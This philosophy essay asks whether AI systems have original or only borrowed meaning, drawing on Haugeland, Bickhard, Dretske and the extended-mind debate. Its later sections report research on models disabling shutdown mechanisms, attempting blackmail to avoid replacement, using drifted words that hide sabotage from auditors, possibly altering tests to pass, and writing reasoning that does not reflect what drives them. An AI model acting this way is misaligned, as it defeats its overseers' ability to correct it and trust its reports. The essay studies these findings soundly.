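DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the algorithm in *Absolute Zero* both start from a language model pre-trained on human text. The "zero" in their names refers to what people add after pre-training. When one of these systems writes "prime number" or "sort the list", it uses words whose meanings it acquired in pre-training. Reinforcement learning may lead to a new proof or program made of parts that were already meaningful.

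David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI has so far relied on human data, but that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning "predominantly from experience". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects this argument with a 2019 essay in which Sutton argued that AI progresses mainly through computing power and learning, not by building in human insight.

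This prediction is about ability, but it also bears on whether AI content is borrowed. An agent that learned by acting in the world and observing the results would have its own direct interactions with things, which Cojocariu found missing in models trained on text. But "predominantly" allows for some human text, and an agent could begin with a language model's inherited vocabulary and then learn a great deal from its own experience. We would then have to ask how much of each state's content still came from the text.

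There is evidence that learning from rewards can produce new knowledge. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects researchers' accounts of systems that surprised them, including first-hand accounts of Go programs that challenged long-held strategies. It concludes that systems trained on rewards can be creative, because rewards reinforce whatever works, even if no human has tried it. A collection of striking anecdotes can show that this happens, but not how often. It also doesn't settle where the content came from. For example, AlphaGo had learned partly from human games before it astonished experts with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol.

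### Words that drift

Even the words a model inherits may change meaning. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that some words in a model's written reasoning had drifted from their ordinary uses. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which reportedly used "fudge" consistently to mean "sabotage". The paper calls the result a dialect that human auditors largely can't interpret.

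That may be too strong, since someone evidently interpreted "fudge". The change is also fairly small, because English speakers already talk about fudging figures. But any consistent drift is a problem for Koch, who relied on training to make a model use words as people do. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer does not necessarily keep the words in the intermediate steps in line with English usage.

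We could still say that "fudge" keeps its English meaning and that o3 misuses it. This is plausible for a single odd sentence. If the model always writes "fudge" when it goes on to sabotage a task, and never otherwise, the English meaning no longer helps us to predict what it will do. Either way, the new use isn't a clear case of original content. The model had learned about sabotage from people, as it had learned the word "fudge". It connected them in a new way, but the connection was between two things that it had inherited. (Whether such written steps are part of a model's thinking is a separate question.)

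*Verifiable Semantics* also proposes a way to limit drift between agents. The method tests agents on the same events and lets them rely only on terms that they apply in nearly the same way. This reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with language models. However, two agents might agree perfectly on how to apply a word such as "fudge" and still not use it as we do.

### New content and original content

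Humans contributed something different in each case:

| System | Symbols | Meanings | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Human codes for pieces and moves | Human for those codes, but not for internal states | Human |
| Agents that invent signals | Human, but without meanings | From training, although humans labelled the objects | Human |
| The Othello network | Human names for squares | Human for the names, but not for the internal record of the board | Human |
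| DeepSeek-R1-Zero and *Absolute Zero* | Human languages and program code | Mostly from human text | Human, with automatic checks |
| o3's "fudge" | An English word | From English, with a new use | Human |

The columns don't matter equally. We most need to know who or what settles the meanings, because other people can teach a child words and choose many of her goals without making her thoughts derived.

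One way to test whether a system's content is borrowed from humans is to ask whether it would change if people interpreted the system differently. If the makers of a Celsius thermometer decided that its figures stood for degrees Fahrenheit, a reading of "19" would mean a much colder temperature, although the instrument itself had not changed. The signals in Kottur and colleagues' game are partly like this, because their meaning follows the researchers' labels for the objects. AlphaZero's internal states are different, because what the network has learned about the bishop stays the same whatever people call the piece, including "elephant", its name in Russian.

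This test isn't enough by itself, since a scar would pass it too. Unlike a scar, AlphaZero's network estimates who will win, and its estimate can be wrong. People invented the rules of chess and chose winning as the goal, but the result of the game, rather than anyone's decision, determines whether the estimate was correct.

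## Goals, stakes and commitments as conditions of original intentionality

AlphaZero's estimate that White will win can be wrong, but AlphaZero doesn't mind losing and will go on existing either way. Some philosophers think this indifference deprives machines of original intentionality. On their view, a state is about something only if it belongs to an agent with a stake in getting things right. They disagree about what the stake has to be.

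### Caring about the truth

In 1979 Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". He later developed the complaint into a theory in *Authentic intentionality* (2002) and in his interview with Pagondiotis. He starts from the premise that if nothing could count as getting something wrong, it would be meaningless to say that anyone had got it right. So to explain how thoughts can be about things, we have to explain how the things themselves can make thoughts right or wrong.

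Haugeland's main example is science. Scientists have skilled ways of making observations, and they have theories that rule some observations out. Suppose a chemist burns phosphorus in a sealed flask and finds that the flask has become lighter. Her theory rules this out. If she takes what Haugeland calls ordinary responsibility, she cares about the conflict, so she looks for a leak, checks the scales and tries again. These checks usually resolve the conflict. If it remains after every check, she may have to face the possibility that the theory is wrong, and Haugeland thinks this takes a deeper kind of responsibility. He calls it authenticity, a term he takes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger.

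Haugeland is confident that computers can't take responsibility. He argues that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, but a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. One might reply that someone who refuses an order out of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland calls this "absurd, and even vile", which is a weak argument. A computer running a chatbot can't refuse to do the network's arithmetic, just as a person's neurons can't refuse to obey the laws of chemistry. We should instead compare how people and chatbots respond to requests, and chatbots do refuse some. They may refuse only because training made refusal likely, but we can't settle that by looking at which program has priority.

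The step from the possibility of error to caring about error is more doubtful. Haugeland says astrology isn't credible because astrologers don't put their claims at risk. But an astrologer who believes that Mars causes quarrels has a false belief about Mars, even if he never checks it. Haugeland requires authentic responsibility only "at least sometimes and in some people", so he could answer that the astrologer belongs to a community where other people do check. In that case an individual can have thoughts about Mars without taking this responsibility, and perhaps a chatbot could too if it belonged to the community in the right way.

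Haugeland also describes authentic responsibility as a prerequisite for the kind of original intentionality that, so far as we know, only humans have. This leaves room for a simpler kind in animals. His condition is therefore more plausible as an account of what objective knowledge requires than of what all content requires.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith takes up Haugeland's theme in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which he dedicated to Haugeland, according to a review by Maya Krishnan quoted on the blog enowning (2020). In a lecture on the same subject, *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith uses "reckoning" for the calculative rationality that computers excel at, and "judgment" for dispassionate, deliberative thought that suits the situation and is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He expects reckoning systems to change the world but thinks nothing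 in AI as currently conceived approaches judgment.

A hospital program that calculates a dose from a patient's record may calculate correctly even though the record describes a child and the patient in the bed is eighty. A doctor with good judgment would notice the mismatch and stop, because she cares what happens to the patient. But a careless doctor who gave the wrong dose would still have had thoughts about the patient, so judgment seems to require more than thoughts with content.

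To meet Haugeland's and Smith's demands, an AI system would have to treat a conflict between its claims and the world as its own problem. It would also sometimes have to give up the standards it had used to judge those claims, even when keeping the standards would be easier.

### Staying in existence

The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard connects error with survival. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) contrasts things that last if left alone, such as atoms, with things that need constant upkeep, such as a candle flame. The flame helps maintain itself, because its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air. For Bickhard, this gives the heat a function, since the flame would go out without it.

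A flame can only burn, but a bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling. It swims while it is heading towards more sugar. When it is heading towards less, it tumbles until it happens to point in a better direction. Swimming helps the bacterium only in certain surroundings, so Bickhard says that when it swims, it presupposes that it is in such surroundings. If an experimenter has replaced the sugar with a sweetener that has no food value, the presupposition is false.

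Bickhard thinks that more complex content also consists in anticipating what will happen if the organism acts. A frog may have one state that indicates it can eat by flicking its tongue to the left, and another that indicates it can eat by flicking to the right. If it flicks to the left and gets a pebble, the frog itself can register that the result isn't what it anticipated. Bickhard criticises other theories for leaving out this ability. Dretske explains a toad's stripe state by its past correlation with bees, but the toad has no access to that correlation and so can't use it to check the state. Bickhard argues that an animal couldn't learn from its errors if it had no way to detect them.

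Dretske could reply that the toad doesn't need to know about the correlation, because getting a sting instead of a meal is the sort of failed anticipation Bickhard describes. The theories seem closer on this point than Bickhard suggests.

They differ more over history. Bickhard borrows a case from Millikan about a lion that, like Davidson's Swampman, suddenly forms with no past. If functions depend on evolutionary history, the lion's heart has no function. Bickhard thinks this is wrong, because the heart keeps the lion alive now. On his account, Swampman could also have thoughts as soon as he formed. The account gives much less support to the idea that language models have thoughts, because they do nothing to keep themselves in existence when they answer a question.

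Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argue for a stricter condition, that a system has goals of its own only if it produces and sustains itself under constant threat of breaking down. A living cell meets this condition. Its chemistry makes its membrane, the membrane stops the chemicals from drifting apart, and the cell dies if these processes stop. Froese and Ziemke belong to the enactive school, which traces the mind to the way organisms keep themselves alive. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who pointed out that a machine exists whether or not it is running, whereas an organism must keep going to exist and is therefore "concerned in existing".

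Self-production alone gives an organism only one standard, survival. Froese and Ziemke therefore add the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo's requirement that the organism monitor whether it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them. A cell that did this could treat some conditions as worse than others before any of them killed it.

Froese and Ziemke leave open the possibility that nonliving things could meet these conditions. They ask AI builders to make a system that generates its own identity "at some level of description", and they accept that the immune system and even social systems can be autonomous in the relevant sense. Building an autonomous system is difficult, however. Froese and Di Paolo examined a computer model produced by artificial evolution and concluded that it didn't fully satisfy the criteria for this kind of autonomy.

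Froese and Ziemke concede that their claim about meaning doesn't follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the theory it supports. They reject the idea that our thoughts are about things because they have representational content that matches an external reality. They aim to explain how things come to matter to an organism. This is worth explaining, but a state might be right or wrong about something that doesn't matter to the system. Bickhard's account, by contrast, is meant to explain content.

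### Pursuing a goal

On a weaker view, a system needs goals but doesn't need to keep itself alive. Froese and Ziemke discuss and reject two versions of this view. Stan Franklin defines an autonomous agent as something that senses its environment and acts on it "to further its own agenda", and he counts a thermostat as one. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart say that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that satisfy a constraint. Their example is a robot on a table that has to keep moving without falling off the edge.

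Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could add a constraint, such as requiring the robot to also stay on one half of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although this would make no difference to the robot itself. In their view, the robot and the thermostat have only the goals that people impose on them. They say the same of a robot that another researcher built with inputs for "hunger" and "thirst", since labelling an input "thirst" doesn't give the robot a desire to drink.

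This is a good objection to letting an observer choose the goal, but it doesn't apply if the goal has shaped how the system works. Training a robot to stay on the left half of the table would give its internal states a standard to meet without anyone deciding what those states were about, as happened with the dog that learned to detect explosives.

The weaker view therefore seems most plausible if it requires only that a system's goals give its states something to succeed or fail at, not that the system chose the goals or cares about them. An artificial system would have to pursue a goal in varied ways, guided by internal states, and change course when those states led to mistakes. A chess program can do this, unlike a simple thermostat.

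### A tired old man, a robot and a program

The proposals give different verdicts on who or what meets their conditions:

| | Person who no longer cares whether he lives | Robot that must recharge its battery | Model trained to correct itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haugeland | Yes, if he still cares about getting things right | No | Only if it takes responsibility for its claims |
| Bickhard | Yes, because his body maintains itself | Comes closer than other robots | Detects errors, but doesn't maintain itself |
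| Froese and Ziemke | Yes, because his body maintains itself | No | No |
| Goals are enough | Yes, while he pursues any goals | Yes | Yes |

An old man who no longer cares whether he lives may still notice that the bus is late. His thought is about the bus, and it would be false if the bus were on time. Bickhard and the enactivists can explain this by pointing out that his cells still repair themselves, however he feels. But his cells would do this whether he was thinking about the bus or about prime numbers, so the repair doesn't explain why his thought is about the bus. It might still be a background condition for having any thoughts, as breathing is for us, but we would then need a reason to think that machines need it too.

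Batteries complicate the question for Bickhard. According to Emerj, he accepts that robots with batteries to charge are farther from equilibrium than other robots, and so a little more like the candle flame. But Singularity Weblog's *Dr. Mark Bickhard* reports his view that robots won't have norms of their own, whatever bodies they have, because they don't depend on staying far from equilibrium. Bickhard sounds more optimistic in *Robots and Representations*, where he says that designing complex interactive robots "inherently yields a form of representation" that is true or false for the robot itself. For Froese and Ziemke, the battery makes no difference, because a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot.

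Suppose we build two identical robots, except that one will lose its memory if its battery runs out. Each learns that there is a socket behind a certain door. Someone then moves the socket, and each robot opens the door, finds only a wall, and searches elsewhere. It would be strange to say that only the robot with the fragile memory had been wrong about the socket. Its mistake could do it more harm, but the content of the mistake seems to be the same. Enactivists would object that the designers imposed this danger too, and that neither robot really produces itself. But if a third robot also rebuilt its own parts, that would explain why it needed electricity without explaining why one of its states was about the socket.

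A model trained to correct itself meets a different part of Bickhard's account, the ability to detect one's own errors. Suppose it runs a program it has written, gets a different result from the one it expected, and repairs the faulty line. The model doesn't have to keep itself alive to do this. This suggests that a system can detect its own errors without maintaining itself, although Bickhard treats the two abilities together.

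Haugeland would want to know why the model repaired the program. If training rewarded only passing a test, the model could earn the same reward by changing the test to accept the wrong result. A programmer who cared about the result wouldn't do that, but she would say so and correct the test if she found that it was wrong. We can check how a model behaves in such cases, so Haugeland's condition has some observable consequences.

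### Goals that nobody assigned

In some experiments, AI agents have appeared to pursue goals of their own. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. Although nobody had given the models the goal of staying switched on, several sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and kept working, even when told not to interfere with it.

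Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, examined an earlier version of this experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They thought the models might be treating the shutdown as an obstacle to their assigned task. When the researchers made it clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the tested models stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues also found that small changes in wording made a large difference. This is what we would expect if resistance was a side effect of the assigned task. Dennett's robot likewise had to work out secondary goals from the one its owner gave it.

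One result in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, is harder to explain in this way. They had models act as an email assistant in a fictional company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Many models sometimes tried to blackmail him. Some did so even when the replacement would pursue the same goals, so the assigned task was not in danger.

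These models may have acquired a goal of avoiding replacement, or they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. The scenario was contrived and seemed to encourage blackmail, and human writing contains many stories about machines that try to save themselves. If a model was continuing such a story, it borrowed the goal from its training text along with the words. We could distinguish these explanations by applying Bennett's test for animals and checking whether the model pursues the same end by many different means, including in situations that don't resemble such stories.

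Even if training produced such a goal by accident, the goal could still be the model's own. People like sugar because sweet food helped their ancestors survive, and their liking for sweetened drinks that harm them is a side effect. We still attribute that liking to them, not to natural selection. Calling a goal a side effect only describes where it came from, so we still have to ask how stable it is and how much of the system's behaviour it explains. On Froese and Ziemke's account, however, even a stable goal of avoiding replacement wouldn't be enough, because the model still wouldn't produce and sustain itself.

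### Correcting mistakes over time

We can also see whether agents that work for long periods stick to their corrections. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model offered a discount to Anthropic's staff, who made up nearly all its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it agreed and announced it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. It had tools for keeping notes, so a lack of memory doesn't fully explain the failure. Newer models with better tools and stricter procedures later ran the shop more successfully, though the procedures may have contributed as much as the models.

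In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui (2025) tested 14 models that hadn't been trained to reason at length before answering. They often failed to correct an error in their own output, though they could correct the same error when a user made it. Adding "Wait" after the error made them much more likely to correct it, so the failures evidently didn't come from a lack of knowledge. Tsui suggests they occur because human-written training examples rarely show someone making a mistake and then fixing it, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a model for doing so.

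A habit of checking can be a model's own even if training instilled it, just as a child's habit can be the child's own even if it was learned at school. A better test of commitment would be whether an agent admits an error when doing so lowers its score and nobody else is likely to find out. The shopkeeping model would probably have failed this test in 2025. But when it went back to offering staff discounts as if staff were a small share of its customers, it was still mistaken about who its customers were.

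## Whether derived content can serve in thinking

The model that ran Anthropic's shop could write notes and read them later. A note such as "No more staff discounts" is written in English, so its content is derived, but a model that acted on it would run the shop better. If derived content can improve a model's decisions in this way, we need to know what original content would add.

Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, suggests that Searle has shown original intentionality to be useless. Searle's Chinese room answers questions as well as a Chinese speaker does, although on Searle's view it has no intentionality of its own. Dietrich's conclusion does not follow, because two systems can do the same thing by different means. People may need original content to hold a conversation even if something else can manage without it.

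### Meanings that make no difference

Dretske thought the distinction matters because we want to explain behaviour. In *Machines and the mental* (1985), he considers a dog that police have trained to wag its tail when it smells marijuana. A certain state occurs in the dog's brain only when marijuana is nearby, so in one sense it means that marijuana is nearby. But Dretske thinks the tail wags because of the state, not because of what the state means. He thinks that when he smells marijuana himself and wags a finger, the meaning of his internal state does help to explain the movement.

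Dretske says the same of machines as of the dog. We can set out his argument about machines as follows:

1. A meaning helps to explain what a system does only if it makes a difference to what the system does.
2. A machine's symbols have meaning only for the people who use it.
3. If those people gave the symbols a different meaning, the machine would behave in the same way.
4. Therefore, the meaning of a machine's symbols doesn't help to explain what the machine does.

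In a passage that Dietrich quotes, Dretske says we need to know what the symbols mean "to the system performing the operations."

Dietrich replies that some symbols do mean something to the machine. To work out x + 1, a program must first look up what "x" stands for. It outputs "7" if "x" stands for "6" and "10" if "x" stands for "9", so what "x" stands for affects what the machine does. However, as Dietrich acknowledges, "x" stands here only for another symbol, the numeral "6", not for the number six, so his example doesn't show that a machine's symbols can be about marijuana or museums.

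A better reply is that people may not be the only source of a symbol's meaning. Suppose a hospital trains a network to examine X-rays and print "fracture" when a bone is broken. The doctors' understanding of the word has no effect on the network. But training may have connected the word to an internal state because that state tended to occur when a bone was broken. If so, we have to mention broken bones to explain why the network prints "fracture", just as we had to mention bees to explain why the toad ducks.

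Dretske himself provides the basis for this reply. A doorbell usually rings because somebody is at the door, and a person who has learned this goes to the door when she hears it. Dretske argues that the connection between bells and visitors has changed how her brain responds to the sound. He compares this to a pair of scales that tips because a bowling ball is heavier than a basketball. A difference in weight is a rather abstract thing, but it has effects. (He later built his account of learning on a similar idea.)

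Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, points out that the doorbell example applies to dogs too. Suppose a dog called Hasso has learned that a bell means there is food in the kitchen. If learning about doorbells lets a person respond to meaning, then Hasso can too, contrary to what Dretske said about the marijuana dog.

Beckermann also denies that a sign's actual meaning can explain behaviour, even in people. If Hasso's owner decides to ring the bell only when it is raining, the bell now means rain, but Hasso will still run to the kitchen. If people responded to meaning itself, someone who shouts when she reads "fire" would also shout when she reads the word for fire in a language she doesn't know. Beckermann concludes that behaviour depends on what a person or animal has learned to associate with a sign.

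Dretske could accept this, because he explains Hasso's run by what the bell indicated while the dog was learning. But the point weakens the contrast between people and machines. The public meaning of a word affects a reader only through what she has learned to do with the word. So if the public meaning of a machine's symbols doesn't act on the machine directly, the machine is like us in that respect. Dretske knew the problem was general, and *It Is What You Think* quotes him on the common worry that what a brain state means will also turn out to explain nothing.

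### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have debated whether derived content can be part of thinking mainly by discussing Otto, an imaginary man introduced by Clark and Chalmers (1998) in *The extended mind*. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because he always has the notebook, can easily consult it and automatically trusts what it contains.

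In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark considers the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. He replies that we don't say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. Otto is so used to the notebook that he consults it without thinking about it, just as Inga consults her memory.

In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) argue that a process is cognitive only if it involves non-derived content, their term for original content. Inga's memory has such content, but the words in Otto's notebook have meaning only by convention, so they conclude that his notes aren't beliefs. Another reason they give, which doesn't depend on content, is that Otto has to turn pages and read, whereas Inga doesn't. They accept that thinking outside the head is possible in principle.

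Clark replies with an example of thinking with an imagined diagram. Suppose a woman wants to know whether any of her colleagues are both vegetarian and free on Friday. She imagines one circle for the vegetarians and another for the people who are free, and puts anyone who is both where the circles overlap. By convention, the overlap stands for people in both groups, yet she is certainly thinking, so it seems conventional content can occur in thought.

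Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, answer that a diagram on paper and a diagram in the mind can get their meanings in different ways. Perhaps nobody would imagine circles for this purpose if people hadn't first invented the convention. But nobody would imagine cars if people hadn't invented them, and we don't conclude that an image of a car has its content by convention. They regard the convention as part of the image's history, not as what makes it mean what it does now. They add that people can agree to use a yellow flag for surrender because they can pick out yellow flags, whereas we can't pick out a pattern of neurons and agree on what it will stand for.

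The comparison with cars isn't quite right, because a car is what the image is about, whereas the woman uses the circles to think about her colleagues. The convention explains how she came to connect the overlap with people who are both vegetarian and free, and nothing in the car example plays that role.

But Adams and Aizawa are right to distinguish the origin of content from what sustains it now. Suppose mathematicians announce tonight that the overlap will stand for things that belong to neither group, and tomorrow's printed diagrams follow the new convention. The woman hasn't heard about it, so she goes on imagining the circles in the old way and still reaches the right conclusion about Friday. She learned the convention from other people, but her own use of the image now sustains its meaning.

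Clark has a stronger example, in which the conventional words are inside the head. He imagines Martians whose brains store exact pictures of printed pages, which they can later recall and read. We would surely count the stored pictures as part of a Martian's memory, although the words in them have their meaning by convention. Clark thinks stored symbols with derived content can serve in thinking if they are connected in the right way to states with original content. Otto's notes meet this condition, because he understands them when he reads them.

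Adams and Aizawa admitted in 2001 that some parts of a thought might have no content of their own, as a comma has none, but they insist that a process with no original content at all isn't cognitive. Whether Otto's notebook meets this condition therefore depends on whether we consider it alone or together with Otto. In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark argues that we should consider them together. Even if only conscious systems could think, he says, we wouldn't require every part of a thinker to be conscious.

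Menary (2010) complains that Adams and Aizawa have no theory of how states get original content, and asks whether the distinction between original and derived content matters to cognition at all. The distinction matters less to Otto's case than it first appears, because both sides can agree that derived content helps Otto think, since he uses the notes to get to the museum. They disagree about whether the notebook is part of his mind or a tool he uses.

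### A model that reads its own reasoning

A reasoning model uses its own text somewhat as Otto uses his notebook. Suppose a user asks how long she will have at a museum that closes at 11:30. The model writes that her train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, so it arrives at 11:05. It then uses "11:05" to work out that she will have 25 minutes. The text remains available, and the model often relies on it even when it is wrong. Tsui found that models failed to correct errors in their own output.

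The words in the reasoning come from English, but how the model uses them doesn't depend on what English speakers decide next. If everyone agreed tonight to write "11:05" for five past twelve, the model would do the same calculation tomorrow. When o3 used "fudge" to mean sabotage, its later steps presumably depended on that use rather than on the dictionary definition. The model resembles Hasso, who runs to the kitchen when he hears the bell even if his owner now means something else by it.

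On Adams and Aizawa's view, however, the model isn't thinking unless something in the process has original content. If the network's internal states have original content, the written steps could contribute to thinking as Otto's notes do. Otherwise, more text won't help, because notes support memory only when someone reads them. So a model's use of its own notes isn't enough to show that it thinks. Nor does the notes' borrowed language show that it doesn't think, since people's notes are in a borrowed language too.

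### Changing the written steps

A model might also write out its reasoning without relying on it, since it may be able to work out the answer from the user's question alone. Researchers have tested this by altering the written steps and checking whether the answer changes.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that deleting or changing a single reasoning step, with the others left in place, had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. This is probably because other steps contained the same information. Similarly, if Otto has written the museum's address on two pages, he can lose one of them and still get there.

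*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers corrupted one step in a model's reasoning and then had the model give a short answer. When they corrupted a step that an automatic detector had labelled CS, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When they corrupted a neighbouring or randomly chosen step instead, it fell by about two points. On one set of problems, corrupting the CS steps raised accuracy by nearly ten points. So some steps matter more than others, and some may do harm, but even corrupting a random step had little effect. The comparison covers only one of the detector's categories, so it may not apply to steps in the others.

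Other experiments try to prevent the model from making up for the missing step. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts a step and deletes everything after it, so that later steps can't repair the damage. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) describes a way to remove a whole failed attempt, starting where the model went wrong.

A model may write a deleted sentence again a few lines later, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, had models regenerate the reasoning repeatedly until the sentence's content was gone. Important statements about what the model planned to do were hard to remove, but removing them had a large effect. By contrast, when models had the chance to blackmail someone to avoid replacement, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether they did so. This suggests that a model's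 stated motive may not drive its behaviour, just as people sometimes give reasons that played little part in what they did.

Hints that the researchers gave a model could also affect its answer without the model mentioning them in its reasoning. The hints gradually influenced what the model wrote, and their influence persisted after the researchers removed them. So a reader who understands every word of the reasoning may still miss something that helped produce the answer.

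Together these results show that written reasoning can affect a model's answers, though much of it is redundant. It is harder to show that the *meaning* of the text has this effect. Changing "11:05" to "12:05" changes both the characters and their meaning, so a machine that responded only to the characters could also give a different answer.

We could test this better by changing the words and the meaning separately. If the model gives the same answer when we replace "11:05" with "five past eleven" or with the same time in French, but a different answer when we change one digit, it is responding to something the three wordings share. Macar and colleagues already have results that point this way, because they removed a sentence's content and not just one wording of it.

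A sceptic could still say that the model has only learned which expressions are interchangeable, which it could also have learned in English*. But a traveller who reads "11:05" on a station board is responding to marks too, and their meaning affects her only because of what she has learned to do with them. She has also stood on platforms and seen whether the trains came, unlike a model that has learned only from text.
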